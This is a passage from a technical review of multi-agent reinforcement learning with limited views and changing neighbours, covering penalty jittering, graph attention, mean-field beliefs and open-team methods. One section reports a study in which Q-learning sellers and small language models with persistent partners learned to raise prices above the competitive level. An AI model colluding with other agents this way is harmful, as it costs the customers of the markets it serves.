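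In the penalty game, one player is the keeper and the other is the kicker, and player 1's choices determine when they swap roles. When both players knew their roles, learning was chaotic or cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. Moderate noise damped the changes in reward but did not stop them. When neither player could tell which role it had, both players' rewards quickly settled at zero. A player could no longer learn separate ways of kicking and saving, and it lost in one role whatever it gained from a habit in the other.

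The social dilemma gives a different reason why hiding information can help. In each round, the agents face either a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always pays more, or a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if the other agent cooperates. With accurate observations, both agents learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. A little noise made things worse, because they sometimes defected in a stag hunt by mistake. Above a critical noise level, cooperating regardless of what they observed became stable and earned each agent 5, though some starting policies still led to defection.

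The critical noise level appears because an uncertain agent responds to an average of the two games. For example, suppose the other agent always cooperates and cooperating in return earns 5. Defecting earns 6 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 in the stag hunt. If an agent observes the wrong game with probability ν, then after observing the prisoner's dilemma it can expect 6 − 3ν from defecting. When ν is above one third, this is less than the 5 it would earn by cooperating.

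The benefit depends on both agents being uncertain. When only one agent's observations were noisy, the informed agent kept defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and earned a payoff of more than 5, while the uninformed agent always cooperated and earned less. In both versions, learning became much slower near the noise level at which the outcome changed.

### What distinguishes the cases

Barfuss and Mann say that their results are too varied to support a general rule. Still, much of the difference depends on what agents do with the information when they can see it. In the penalty game, knowing the roles lets each player keep responding to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing the game tells each agent when to defect. Hiding this information from both agents prevents these responses. In the load example, a robot needs to know where its partner is to cooperate. Without that information,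 it has to act on an average that changes as its partner learns.

Memory can also help. In the switching task, remembering one action turned the worst result into the best. In the grid task, remembering one action or one earlier observation halved the gap between the agent and one with a full view. But the agents that benefited from a limited view in the two-player games had no memory, and a longer history might help them work out which game or role they were in. Barfuss and Mann did not report whether a longer history changes the steadying effect.

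Exploration also has different effects with one learner than with many. In the switching task, it got the agent out of a cycle. In Weng and Lee's population, each agent's exploration also made its neighbours' actions a less reliable guide to their later behaviour, and every agent trained on the resulting experience.

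## Why does prediction get worse when an agent's neighbours keep changing?

In Weng and Lee's population, every agent kept the same four neighbours throughout training. Robots, cars and pedestrians move, so the agents within their sight range come and go. Neighbour turnover, the rate at which new neighbours replace old ones, can make prediction worse even if no agent changes its policy.

### How fast do neighbours change?

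A rough calculation, meant only as an illustration, gives a sense of scale. Suppose agents spread evenly over an open floor and each moves in a straight line at speed v, in a random direction, without reacting to the others. The average speed of one agent relative to another is then 4v/π. With ρ agents per cell, an agent with sight range V has ρπV² others in view, and 8ρVv/π new ones enter its view at each step. Dividing the number in view by the number of arrivals gives the mean time a neighbour stays in view:

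π²V / (8v).

For V = 5 cells and v = 1 cell per step, a neighbour stays in view for about 6 steps on average, so about 16 per cent of the neighbours change at each step. Only about 30 per cent of the neighbours in view now will still be in view five steps later.

Doubling the sight range halves the turnover rate but quadruples the number of neighbours to track. With one agent for every ten cells, the number in view rises from 8 to 31, and newcomers per step rise from 1.3 to 2.5. Real agents react to each other, so these figures can be far off. For example, robots that queue in a corridor may stay in view much longer.

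### What turnover does to a predictor

Many neural networks expect a fixed list of numbers as input. If a designer reserves one slot for each neighbour, some slots are empty when few neighbours are in view, and there may be too few slots in a crowd. The designer must also choose an order, and five neighbours can fill five slots in 120 different orders. If slots go by distance, two robots that swap ranks also swap slots, although the scene has hardly changed. Jiang, Dun and colleagues (2018) report in *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* that input order severely affects a method that processes neighbours one after another with a recurrent network. Averaging over the neighbours works for any number of them in any order, but they found that it improved performance only marginally. According to the review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), such pooling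 collapses the whole neighbourhood into one vector, whereas a graph of agents and their connections preserves information about who influences whom.

A recurrent policy can combine several glimpses of the same neighbour into a better estimate, but if the neighbours keep changing, after a few steps much of its memory may describe agents that have left. Jiang and colleagues make this point about attention weights, which set how much each neighbour counts in an agent's decision. Smoothing the weights over time might help when the neighbours stay the same, but an average over different neighbours has no clear meaning.

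When a new neighbour comes into view, the agent has no history of its behaviour from which to predict what it will do. LIAM needed about ten steps to predict its speaker–listener partner reliably. At that rate, a neighbour that stayed in view for six steps would leave before the agent could predict it reliably.

Turnover also affects learning from rewards. Q-learning bases the value of one situation partly on the value of the next. If the neighbours change in between, the two values describe different sets of agents. For example, robot 1's value may fall because a third robot came into view, regardless of what robot 1 did. Jiang and colleagues found that a fast-changing graph can make it hard for a Q-network to converge, so they use the current set of neighbours for both values during training. This makes learning steadier, but the second value leaves out newcomers and still counts agents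 that have left.

An agent's own actions help determine who its neighbours are. For example, a robot that backs away from another may lose sight of it. If the agent's policy changes, it may therefore see different neighbours, for different lengths of time, than it did when its predictor was trained.

### Agents that back away and forget

DeWeese and Qu found in 2024 that this last effect can trap agents even when a planner has computed their policies from a correct model. They called this penalty jittering. Their 2025 paper gives an example with five squares in a row. Staying on the leftmost square earns 200 per step, staying on the rightmost earns 50, and two agents on the same square incur a penalty of 500. One agent starts on the leftmost square and the other in the middle, and each sees one square ahead.

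The second agent sees nobody, so it moves left towards the larger reward. It then sees the first agent and turns back towards the smaller reward. One step later the first agent is out of view, and the second agent, which has no memory of it, moves left again. It repeats these two moves forever. The team earns a discounted total of 2,000, all from the first agent, compared with the 2,405 it would earn if both agents could see the whole row.

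Both the Amalgam and Cutoff policies cause jittering, but the Cutoff policy is especially prone to it because it treats every separation as permanent. A single step out of view then appears to remove the danger for good. Jittering does not arise when agents earn a reward for being close, because forgetting a partner makes returning less attractive. Instead, the agents may part and never meet again, as they did in the aisle simulation.

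### Planning for agents out of view

In their 2025 paper, DeWeese and Qu addressed this with extended cutoff policies, which separate how far an agent sees from how far it plans. They call the planning distance the "thinking radius". The version with memory works as follows:

1. Before the task starts, a planner computes the best actions for agents that can coordinate within the thinking radius and never interact again after separating.
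2. During the task, each agent keeps an estimate of the position of every agent it has seen. Agents in the same group share their estimates and keep the one based on the most recent sighting.
3. The group assumes that remembered agents follow the same plan, and moves each estimate to the most likely next position.
4. The group takes the planned action for the arrangement of visible and remembered agents.

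Other policies in the class place imagined agents at random positions. The class also includes the Amalgam, Cutoff and First Step policies, which assume that no agents are out of view.

In the row of five squares, a thinking radius of 2 does not help. With a radius of 3, the second agent reaches the rightmost square, four squares from its partner, then forgets the partner and walks back. It collects 50 once every six steps, and the team's total is 2,070. With a radius of 4, the second agent takes one wrong step to the left, then walks to the rightmost square and stays there, and the team's total is 2,328.

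DeWeese and Qu proved that every policy in the class loses at most βγ^(c−1)/(1 − γ) compared with a team that sees everything, where c is again ⌊(V − R)/2⌋. β depends on the thinking radius and the planning horizon, but most of it is the fixed term (4 + γ + 5γ²)/(1 − γ). If the team's reward never exceeds 1 per step, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound is uninformative unless the sight range is at least 77. Remembering other agents therefore hardly changes the worst case.

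A second result is more useful when the sight range is short. If nothing in the environment is random and all the agents start within view of each other, the policy with memory approaches the best possible performance as the thinking radius and planning horizon grow. Each agent can then work out where the others are, even if it never sees them again.

The simulations show both the benefit and what happens when these conditions fail. The table gives discounted total rewards.

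| Situation | Full view | Amalgam | Cutoff | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of five squares | 2,405 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,328 |
| A parked agent blocks the free route, and the other route has a toll | 73.5 | 0 | 0 | 70.6 |
| An agent earns more for returning to its partner from further away | 200 | 10 | 140 | 200 |
| Two agents approach one target and see each other only on contact | 8.9 | −1,088 | −1,088 | −202 |
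| A partner's state changes at random while out of view | 160.1 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 81.5 |
| An agent nobody has seen heads for the same reward | 8,748 | 8,748 | 8,748 | 7,933 |
| An agent nobody has seen forces a partner to change its plan | 95.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the agents with memory still lost 202 because they had to incur the penalty once before they had anything to remember. DeWeese and Qu designed the last three situations to mislead the policy with memory. In the fifth, the partner takes one of two states, with probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent. The policy remembers only the more likely one, so the agent gives up a guaranteed reward to match it. A belief that kept both probabilities could avoid this mistake. DeWeese and Qu also suggest dropping estimates with low confidence.

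They also simulated 100 agents that moved between rooms with a sight range of 3 and a thinking radius of 5. In 1,000 steps, the agents reached 7,705 randomly assigned exits without a collision, and none got stuck. But about 89 per cent of the groups contained only one agent. In groups of four or more, the agents cleared their memory and used a simple rule, so the simulation provides little evidence about dense crowds. They also didn't compare these agents with ones that used a policy without memory.

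### When partners persist and everyone learns

The agents in these simulations follow computed plans. When agents learn, turnover also changes the experience they learn from. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, using pairs of competing sellers that set their prices simultaneously. Each run had four agents and 16 parallel markets and lasted 8,000 rounds. Each agent chose prices from a table of values that it updated by Q-learning. A small language model attached to the table had almost no influence on the price.

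Each episode had a 0.02 probability of ending after every round, so episodes lasted 50 rounds on average. In half of the runs, each agent kept the same partner throughout. In the other half, a random draw re-paired the agents at the end of every episode, about 160 times per run. The price history stayed with the position in the market, so after re-pairing, an agent could have a record of a rival that had left.

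Arslan and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a single owner of both firms would earn. Keeping the same partner raised profits by 0.27 (95 per cent interval 0.20 to 0.35), and profits were higher in all 20 pairs of runs. Prices rose by 17 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

The effect lasted longer when agents could not see their rival's prices. At the end of training, the gap in profits was 0.52 when prices were hidden and 0.15, with an interval that included zero, when they were visible. In longer runs of a million rounds, re-paired agents narrowed the gap only when they could see prices. A limited view may therefore make turnover more harmful, although hiding prices also gave the agents a smaller table to learn.

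Arslan and colleagues had registered their main predictions before the experiment:

- Profits would be higher with a persistent partner. This held.
- Agents with a persistent partner would punish price cuts more. The result was inconclusive.
- Trained agents would earn less with an agent that was not their partner. This held, with a drop of 0.18.
- Hiding the rival's past prices from trained agents would weaken punishment. The test did not confirm this.

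Arslan and colleagues then tested a possible explanation called spontaneous coupling. Two learners that keep meeting learn from the same run of prices, so their value estimates can rise together without either one reacting to the other. They wrote down 15 further predictions before the relevant runs or analyses. Seven held in direction, one held in part, four failed and three could not be scored. One prediction that held was that the effect would vanish with only two agents, since each always meets the same partner. In 25 further sets of runs, the difference was −0.025, with an interval of −0.065 to 0.015, which includes zero. This result also rules out the carried-over price history as the main cause. But they had expected coupling to develop more slowly when prices were hidden, and its signature was stronger there.

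Replacing partners may not itself cause the effect. Profits fell as far when agents drew new partners after only a quarter of episodes as when they did so after every episode. Profits also fell when each agent had about three permanent partners in different markets. Those agents earned only 0.05 more than agents who drew new partners after every episode, whereas agents with one permanent partner earned 0.23 more. A learner with several partners has to respond to an average of their behaviour, whether or not any of them leaves. The test with three partners was small, though, and the interval for the 0.05 difference ran from −0.07 to 0.17.

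In an extra experiment, untrained language models set prices from a prompt that listed their own last 30 rounds but not the rival's price. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model earned profits of 0.48 with a persistent partner and 0.04 when partners changed every round. When the prompt listed only rounds with the current partner, profits with changing partners rose to 0.25. Mixing several rivals in one history may therefore explain about half of the gap, though this change also made the listed rounds older. Mistral and OLMo models earned similarly high profits with persistent and changing partners.

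### Fixed and changing graphs in forecasting

Research on forecasting movement measures prediction more directly. The model observes recorded trajectories from outside, usually with every entity in view. *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) introduced NRI, a method that learns which entities affect each other without labelled examples. One network assigns each pair of entities a type of relation, which can be "no interaction". Another predicts the next positions by passing information along the inferred relations. NRI infers a single graph of these relations for the whole recording.

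*Dynamic Neural Relational Inference for Forecasting Trajectories* (Graber and Schwing, 2020) uses a separate interaction graph for each time step instead of one fixed graph. During training, one network infers each graph from both past and future movements. Another learns to predict the graph from past movements alone, because future movements aren't available in a real forecast.

In Graber and Schwing's simplest test, two particles moved at constant speed and pushed a third away whenever they came within a distance of 1, the dependence range. The third particle's dependences therefore changed as the others passed. The inferred relations were scored by F1, which combines the share of them that are correct with the share of true relations the model finds. The dynamic version scored 54.3 out of 100, while the fixed graph scored 27.1 and also predicted the trajectories less accurately.

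The dynamic version also predicted basketball players' movements and recorded human walking better than the fixed graph did. For recordings of a person jumping, it beat the fixed graph but did about as well as simpler models that infer no relations.

In these tests, the relations changed but the entities stayed the same. In Graber and Schwing's fourth dataset, of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at road junctions, the entities themselves changed. There, the dynamic version clearly outperformed a model that connected all entities with a single type of relation. But NRI could not run on this dataset because it requires the same entities throughout, so fixed and changing inferred graphs were not compared when entities changed. According to *Learning Disease-Sensitive Latent Interaction Graphs From Noisy Cardiac Flow Measurements* (2026), Yang and colleagues found the same limitation in 2025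 when they applied NRI to multi-agent systems. *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (2026) tries to reconstruct agents whose whole trajectories are missing, together with their interactions.

Later results mostly favour changing graphs, but the gains can be small. *EvolveGraph* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) forecasts trajectories with graphs that it re-infers at intervals. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper noted that the changing graph did better than the fixed one but that their errors were very close, and asked for tests over longer periods. In tests of *ProgD* (2025) on a driving dataset, forecasts got worse when a fixed graph represented the future scene. Removing the connections between vehicles and lanes worsened forecasts more than removing the connections between vehicles, which suggests that some of the useful information in a driver's surroundings does not depend on who the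 neighbours are. The model in *Time-varying Interaction Graph ODE for Dynamic Graph Representation Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the strength of several types of interaction vary over time, and it outperformed earlier methods on six datasets. It assumes a fixed set of nodes, so it addresses changing relations but not nodes joining or leaving.

A graph can also change too readily. If an agent drifts in and out of sight range, its connection repeatedly breaks and re-forms although its influence has hardly changed. Shebly, Sarhangzadeh and Oner (2026), in *Direction-Aware Kinematics-Conditioned Graph Hypernetwork for Human Trajectory Prediction*, address this in a pedestrian forecaster with two thresholds. The model scores each pair of pedestrians on measures such as how fast they are approaching and how soon they will be closest. A connection starts when the score reaches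 the higher threshold and ends only when it falls below the lower one. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, a score that wavers between 0.45 and 0.65 creates one lasting connection instead of many short ones. Jiang and colleagues hold the neighbours fixed between two steps of training for a similar reason.

### Separating turnover from partners' learning

When an agent's predictions get worse during training, its neighbours may have changed their policies or other agents may have replaced them. An experimenter can separate the two by varying each on its own:

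| | Same neighbours throughout | Neighbours replaced on a schedule |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbours' policies frozen** | effect of the limited view alone | adds turnover |
| **Neighbours still learning** | adds learning | adds both |

The experimenter has to set the turnover schedule, because if agents choose their own movements, learning changes how they move and therefore changes the turnover. The agents in all four conditions should meet the same number of different partners, or the effects of turnover will be mixed with those of variety, as the test with three permanent partners shows. Replacing a neighbour with an exact copy of itself would isolate the effect of lost history, because the newcomer would behave like the agent that left.

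Existing studies cover parts of this table. Weng and Lee studied neighbours that learned but were not replaced, and Mon-Williams and colleagues studied a frozen partner that was replaced. Arslan and colleagues come closest to a full comparison. They controlled the pairings while all the agents learned, then froze trained agents and gave them new partners. With table-based learners and visible prices, agents from persistent pairs lost 0.28 when they met a complete stranger, and agents trained with changing partners lost 0.18. This difference was too uncertain to show that persistent pairs had adapted specifically to each other.

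Arslan and colleagues did not train agents against frozen partners, and each market had only two sellers, so the size of the neighbourhood never changed. They also measured profits and prices, not how well agents predicted each other. An easier check, available in any training run that includes a predictor, is to sort the predictor's errors by how long each neighbour has been in view. Large errors for newcomers that shrink the longer those neighbours stay suggest turnover is the cause. If errors also grow for neighbours that have been in view for a long time, the neighbours' learning is a more likely cause.

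## Which learning methods cope with neighbours that come and go?

Neighbours that come and go disrupt an agent's input, memory and learning targets, and each available method solves only some of these problems. The methods also differ in whether agents must exchange messages, recognise each other or train together.

### Attention over whoever is present

DGN, the graph network of Jiang and colleagues, accepts any number of neighbours in any order. Each agent is a node in a graph with links to its current neighbours. A network encodes agent i's observation as a vector hᵢ, and neighbours send each other these vectors. Agent i then gives itself and each neighbour a weight:

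αᵢⱼ = exp(τ · W_Q hᵢ · W_K hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(τ · W_Q hᵢ · W_K hₖ),

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, τ is a scaling factor and the sum runs over agent i and its neighbours. Agent i's new vector combines everyone's vectors in these proportions. DGN does this eight times in parallel with different matrices, so that an agent can attend to different things at once.

The weights add up to one, whoever is present. If three agents have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third leaves, the other two weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the ratio between them stays the same.

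A second layer repeats the exchange with the new vectors, which already contain information from each sender's own neighbours. An agent therefore receives information from two links away while communicating only with its neighbours, but agents must exchange a second round of messages before every action. In a battle game, learning was steadier with two layers than with one.

In that game, 20 agents fight 12 stronger enemies on a 30 × 30 grid, and each sees the 11 × 11 cells around it. An enemy dies after six hits, so agents have to keep attacking it together. Whenever a fighter dies, a new one appears at a random place, which makes neighbours change throughout the game. Jiang and colleagues compared DGN with reduced versions of it and with several other methods, two of which are in the table:

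| Method | Mean reward | Kills per death |
|---|---|---|
| DGN | 0.91 | 2.27 |
| Without the penalty that keeps attention consistent | 0.84 | 2.06 |
| Without the penalty, and with plain averaging instead of attention | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| Mean-field Q-learning, which uses neighbours' average action | 0.70 | 2.09 |
| Independent Q-learning | −0.03 | 0.03 |

Attention contributes much more to DGN's advantage than the penalty does. In two other tasks, the penalty helped slightly or made no difference.

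DGN also coped with more agents than it had trained with. In a routing task, each agent is a data packet that chooses its path through a network of 20 routers, and a new packet enters whenever one reaches its destination. DGN trained with 20 packets. With 60, its packets took 12.6 steps on average, compared with 14.7 for packets that followed the shortest path and waited at busy links. DGN stayed ahead up to 140 packets, beyond which the network was too congested for better routing to help.

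Jiang and colleagues did not test neighbourhoods of changing size, however, because the software they used could not handle them. Instead, they gave every agent exactly three neighbours. When they varied this number in a food-gathering task, performance improved from one neighbour to three, but four did no better than one. Attention therefore did not filter out all the unhelpful input.

### Holding the neighbours fixed during learning

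As the previous section mentioned, DGN uses the same neighbours for two successive steps during training. Its learning target for agent i is

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Q(O′ᵢ, a′),

where O′ᵢ contains the next observations of agent i and its current neighbours. Holding the neighbours fixed trades bias for stability.

Suppose robot 1's next position has a value of 6 if robot 1 is alone there and 2 if robot 3 has arrived, which happens in 30 per cent of cases. The step itself gives no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A target that includes robot 3's arrival is 5.4 in 70 per cent of cases and 1.8 in the rest. Its average of 4.32 is correct, but its variance is about 2.7. A target that assumes the neighbours stay fixed is always 5.4. It has no variance, but it is 1.08 too high, and more training data cannot correct the error.

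DGN's error is probably smaller than this, because only robot 3's message is missing. Robot 1's own next observation is still part of O′ᵢ and may show robot 3. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the value function should ideally learn on the changing graph. In the battle game, training converged faster with the fixed graph, but they did not measure the bias. The bias affects only training, since agents act on their current neighbours' messages.

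The consistency penalty also depends on holding the neighbours fixed. It adds to the loss

λ · Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log(αᵢⱼ / α′ᵢⱼ),

averaged over the eight sets of weights, where α′ᵢⱼ is the weight one step later and λ is 0.03. Suppose an agent's weights for itself and two neighbours change from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The sum is 0.42, so the penalty is about 0.012. Without the fixed graph, the two sets of weights could refer to different agents and the comparison would be meaningless. In the battle game, agents trained without the penalty more often abandoned a manoeuvre when a friend or enemy appeared nearby.

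### A belief about the average agent

Agents that cannot exchange messages can still observe what their neighbours do. Mean-field methods replace the other agents' individual actions with their average, so an agent learns a value Q(s, a, ā), where ā lists the share of agents choosing each action. With 49 other agents and five actions, ā has five entries, whereas there are 5⁴⁹ possible joint actions for those agents. Because ā doesn't record which agent took which action, replacing one neighbour with another that acts the same way leaves it unchanged. But the original method assumes that each agent can observe everyone's actions.

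*Partially Observable Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact average with a belief about it. Each agent keeps a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to possible sets of action shares. Its parameters act like counts, which the agent increases as it observes actions. Suppose the actions are attack, move and wait, and each count starts at one. After the agent observes four attacks and two moves, the counts are 5, 3 and 1, and the expected shares are 56, 33 and 11 per cent. A plain average would give 67, 33 and 0 per cent, and would be undefined if no neighbour were in view. The agent draws several samples from the distribution and uses their average as ā. The randomness of sampling also encourages exploration.

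One study covers two rules for which agents are visible. Under the first, an agent observes everyone within a fixed radius. Under the second, visibility is random, and the probability of observing an agent at distance d is λe^(−λd). With λ = 1, this is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 3. The method for random visibility keeps a second belief, about how visibility falls with distance, and adds a sample from it to the value function's input. This helps an agent judge the risk of attacking when other agents may be near but unseen.

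The theoretical guarantee covers only the fixed radius. It limits the gap between the learned values and those of a Nash equilibrium to 2D, where

D = M L log(2/δ) / (2n) + K√2.

Here L is the number of actions, n is the number of samples, and M and K measure how strongly the value depends on the average action and on the agent's own action. More samples shrink the first term but not the second. K√2 is at least as large as the biggest difference in value between any two of the agent's actions, so the bound allows errors large enough to rank its actions wrongly. The proof also assumes agents have access to the full state.

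The experiments are better evidence. In one game, two teams of 25 agents fought each other, and each agent could see only six to eight of the 50 on average. Under both visibility rules, the new methods won more than half of 1,000 games against each alternative, including the original mean-field method and independent Q-learning. With random visibility, the version with the second belief also beat the version without it. The new methods also won the direct contests in two further games, although their lead during training in a predator–prey game was not statistically significant.

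An average also hides which neighbour does what. At the junction, if one robot turns and another drives on, robot 1 needs to know which of them is in its way. Losing this information may be one reason mean-field Q-learning scored lower than DGN in the battle game.

### A separate record for each teammate

Graph-based policy learning, or GPL, keeps track of individuals. It trains one learner to work with unfamiliar teammates, each with a fixed policy, that can enter or leave at any step without notice. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, combined three parts:

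1. A recurrent network summarises each teammate's behaviour as a vector that represents its type. When a teammate leaves, the learner's records of the others remain intact.
2. An agent model uses these vectors to predict the probability qⱼ(aⱼ) of each teammate's next action. It is a graph network, so it can take into account how teammates influence each other.
3. A joint value function estimates how everyone's actions affect the learner's return, as a sum of terms for individuals and pairs:

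Q(s, **a**) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Σⱼ,ₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ).

The learner averages Q over its teammates' predicted actions to get a value for each of its own actions. With five teammates that have five actions each, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations to consider for each of the learner's actions. Because Q is a sum of terms, the learner needs only about 300 terms for each action instead. When a teammate leaves, its terms drop out of the sum.

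The joint value function also helps to assign credit. When a teammate collects food, an ordinary Q-learner may attribute the reward to its own action, while GPL can attribute it to the teammate's. Rahman and colleagues identified this as the main reason for GPL's results. In three environments, including level-based foraging, GPL earned significantly higher returns on most tasks than the alternatives, one of which was based on DGN. It also did better than them with team sizes and combinations it had not met in training.

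This version of GPL assumes that the learner sees the full state and its teammates' past actions. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) removed that assumption by adding a belief about the hidden state, including which teammates exist and what they are doing. The paper compared three ways to form this belief. A particle filter keeps many guesses and gives more weight to those that fit the observations. An autoencoder compresses its input into a vector, from which a second network reconstructs the relevant information. A variational autoencoder produces a probability distribution instead of a single vector.

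The particle filter was significantly better at inferring that an unseen teammate existed, but knowing this is of little use to an agent that cannot predict what the teammate will do. The autoencoder earned significantly higher returns, represented the state of the environment and the teammates' actions more accurately, and adapted better to new teammates and team sizes.

GPL controls only one agent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, trained several agents to work alongside others they do not control. They derived each agent's share of the team reward from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings by contribution. Agent i's share is

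Rᵢ = R − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Vⱼ(s) − γVⱼ(s′)).

For example, if a task ends with a reward of 10 and agent i's only partner had a value of 8 just before, agent i's share is 2. With this rule and a related change to their learning targets, two existing methods learned more efficiently and cooperated better with unfamiliar types of teammate. But the team stayed the same throughout each episode, so the results do not show how the agents would react to a change midway.

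### Messages that stop after training

Messages can also help a team learn even if its members cannot communicate afterwards. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) presents DNA-MARL, in which each agent has its own observations and reward, and there is no central trainer. The goal is to maximise the average reward across the agents, which none of them observes. An agent that learned only from its own reward might, for example, compete with its teammates for the same food.

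After each training episode, every agent computes its own learning target, the reward plus the discounted value of its next observation. The agents then average these targets over several rounds of messages:

yᵢ(k + 1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(k),

where k counts the rounds and the weights Wᵢⱼ are zero for agents without a link. The links change at random from round to round. Suppose four agents start with targets of 12, 0, 0 and 0. If the first is linked to the second and the third to the fourth, their targets become 6, 6, 0 and 0. If the next round links the first to the third and the second to the fourth, all four have 3, the team average. A missing link delays agreement, but the total stays at 12, so it does not distort the result. The agents also average their network parameters from time to time, but never share their observations. Varela and colleagues suggest that this would suit power producers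 who want to cooperate without revealing their costs.

They tested an actor-critic version and a Q-learning version on three foraging tasks and three tasks from Multi-Particle Environments. The table shows results for the hardest foraging task and a pursuit task called Tag. Each score is the average return over ten runs at the best of 41 checkpoints.

| Training | Foraging, actor-critic | Tag, actor-critic | Foraging, Q-learning | Tag, Q-learning |
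|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central trainer | 0.53 | 26.6 | 0.56 | 23.3 |
| DNA-MARL | 0.52 | 26.1 | 0.51 | 15.8 |
| Independent learning | 0.45 | 19.1 | 0.42 | 15.5 |

The actor-critic version came close to the central trainer in all six tasks. The Q-learning version gained almost nothing in Tag and scored below independent learning in two other tasks, although those differences were not significant. An earlier method that averages only the critics' parameters scored 0.41 in foraging and 19.6 in Tag, about the same as independent learning, so averaging the targets was the important step.

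DNA-MARL tolerates changes in which agents can communicate with each other, but not changes in team membership. Varela and colleagues kept the set of agents fixed, and after training each agent acts on its own observations.

### When agents and tasks both change

Two methods from 2026 address teams whose members and tasks change during an episode. Both were tested on firefighting simulations in which fires ignite, spread and burn out on a small grid. Agents that run out of suppressant leave to refill and then come back.

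In a network with one output for each action, the output for "fight fire 3" has no meaning once fire 3 is out. *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose from a list of the fires that are burning. It summarises the team by the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of its members' features. It then scores each fire by comparing this summary with a description of the fire, and turns the scores into probabilities. The list can grow or shrink without any change to the network. During training, a central critic evaluates the whole team with a graph that links agents to fires.

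The summary has the same length for any team, but it can fail to reflect the team's size. A team of four and a team of eight made up of two copies of the first have almost the same summary, unless one of the features contains the number of agents.

The table shows average returns in the most changeable setting. MOHITO is a method for changing tasks, and DICG learns which agents should coordinate.

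| Method | Trained and tested on 3 × 3 | Trained and tested on 4 × 4 | Trained on 2 × 3, tested on 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | 80.5 | 149.4 | 5.0 |
| DICG | 40.8 | 74.4 | 25.3 |
| DGN | 31.6 | 64.2 | 27.2 |
| MOHITO | 47.2 | 33.9 | −4.6 |

PLATO was far ahead on the grids it had trained on. However, the learned alternatives were weak, given that a simple rule of always fighting the strongest fire scored 80.6 on the 4 × 4 grid. On new grids, PLATO's results were mixed. It fell behind DICG and DGN when moved from 2 × 3 to 3 × 3, but led with 50.4 to DICG's 21.5 when moved from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5. These tests changed the grid and the fires but kept the same team, so they don't show whether PLATO can handle unseen team sizes. PLATO also assumes that agents see all fires and teammates, and Saleh Abadi and colleagues leave limited views to future work.

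Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, took up limited views. As with fixed teams, a critic that receives the global state can push agents towards behaviour that depends on information they will not have. TANDEM evaluates the same critic twice for each agent, once with the global state and once with everything the agent cannot observe masked out. Each evaluation gives an advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. If the global advantage G and the local advantage W have the same sign, the agent learns from W. If they disagree, a gate mixes in G:

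χ = tanh(max(0, −G · W) / m), and advantage = χG + (1 − χ)W,

where m is the typical spread of the products G · W. Suppose m = 1. If G = 2 and W = −1, then χ = 0.96 and the agent learns from an advantage of 1.89, so the global evaluation almost completely replaces the local one. If G = −0.5 and W = 0.5, then χ = 0.24 and the result is 0.26, so the agent still treats the action as a good one. The gate cannot help if both evaluations are wrong in the same way.

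TANDEM had the highest average return in eight of nine test settings, which covered short-range sensing, noisy sensors and firefighting. The firefighting results show how much the gate contributed:

| Firefighting setting | TANDEM | TANDEM, local advantage only | MAPPO | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and fires change | 290.1 | 272.6 | 251.5 | 284.5 |
| Fires change faster | 306.6 | 309.8 | 315.3 | 290.5 |
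| Nothing changes or is hidden | 48.0 | 48.0 | 42.4 | 19.7 |

COMA, like MAPPO, is an actor-critic method with a centralised critic. TANDEM's gate made a significant difference only in the first setting. In the last setting, the gate never opened but TANDEM still beat MAPPO, so some of TANDEM's lead must have another cause, such as the design of its critic. In a search task with a short view, TANDEM scored 6.91, while a version that learned only from the global advantage scored 9.10.

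Each method was trained once per setting, from the same random seed, and the statistical tests compared 100 episodes played by the resulting policies. The tests show that one trained policy beat another, but not that the methods would rank the same if they were trained again.

### What the methods need and what the tests changed

| Method | What agents need when acting | What training needs | What changed in the tests |
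|---|---|---|---|
| DGN | messages from neighbours at every step | shared network and pooled experience | fighters replaced during a game; more packets than in training |
| Mean-field beliefs | visible neighbours' actions, not their identities | other agents that learn the same way | who is visible, sometimes at random |
| GPL | each teammate's identity and past actions; with the 2022 extension, only a partial view | varied teammates with fixed policies | members during an episode; unseen team sizes and teammates |
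| DNA-MARL | own observation | messages over changing links, no central trainer | links between agents, not members |
| PLATO | full view of agents and fires | central trainer | members and fires during an episode; unseen grids |
| TANDEM | own observation | central trainer with the global state | members and fires during an episode; unseen layouts |

These tests involve different kinds of turnover. A firefighter that returns after refilling has the same policy as before, so its teammates never face unfamiliar behaviour. A replacement in the battle game is a new agent, but it behaves like the one it replaced because DGN gives every agent the same network. GPL's experiments include newcomers that behave differently, and so come closest to a warehouse where robots from another supplier arrive during a shift.

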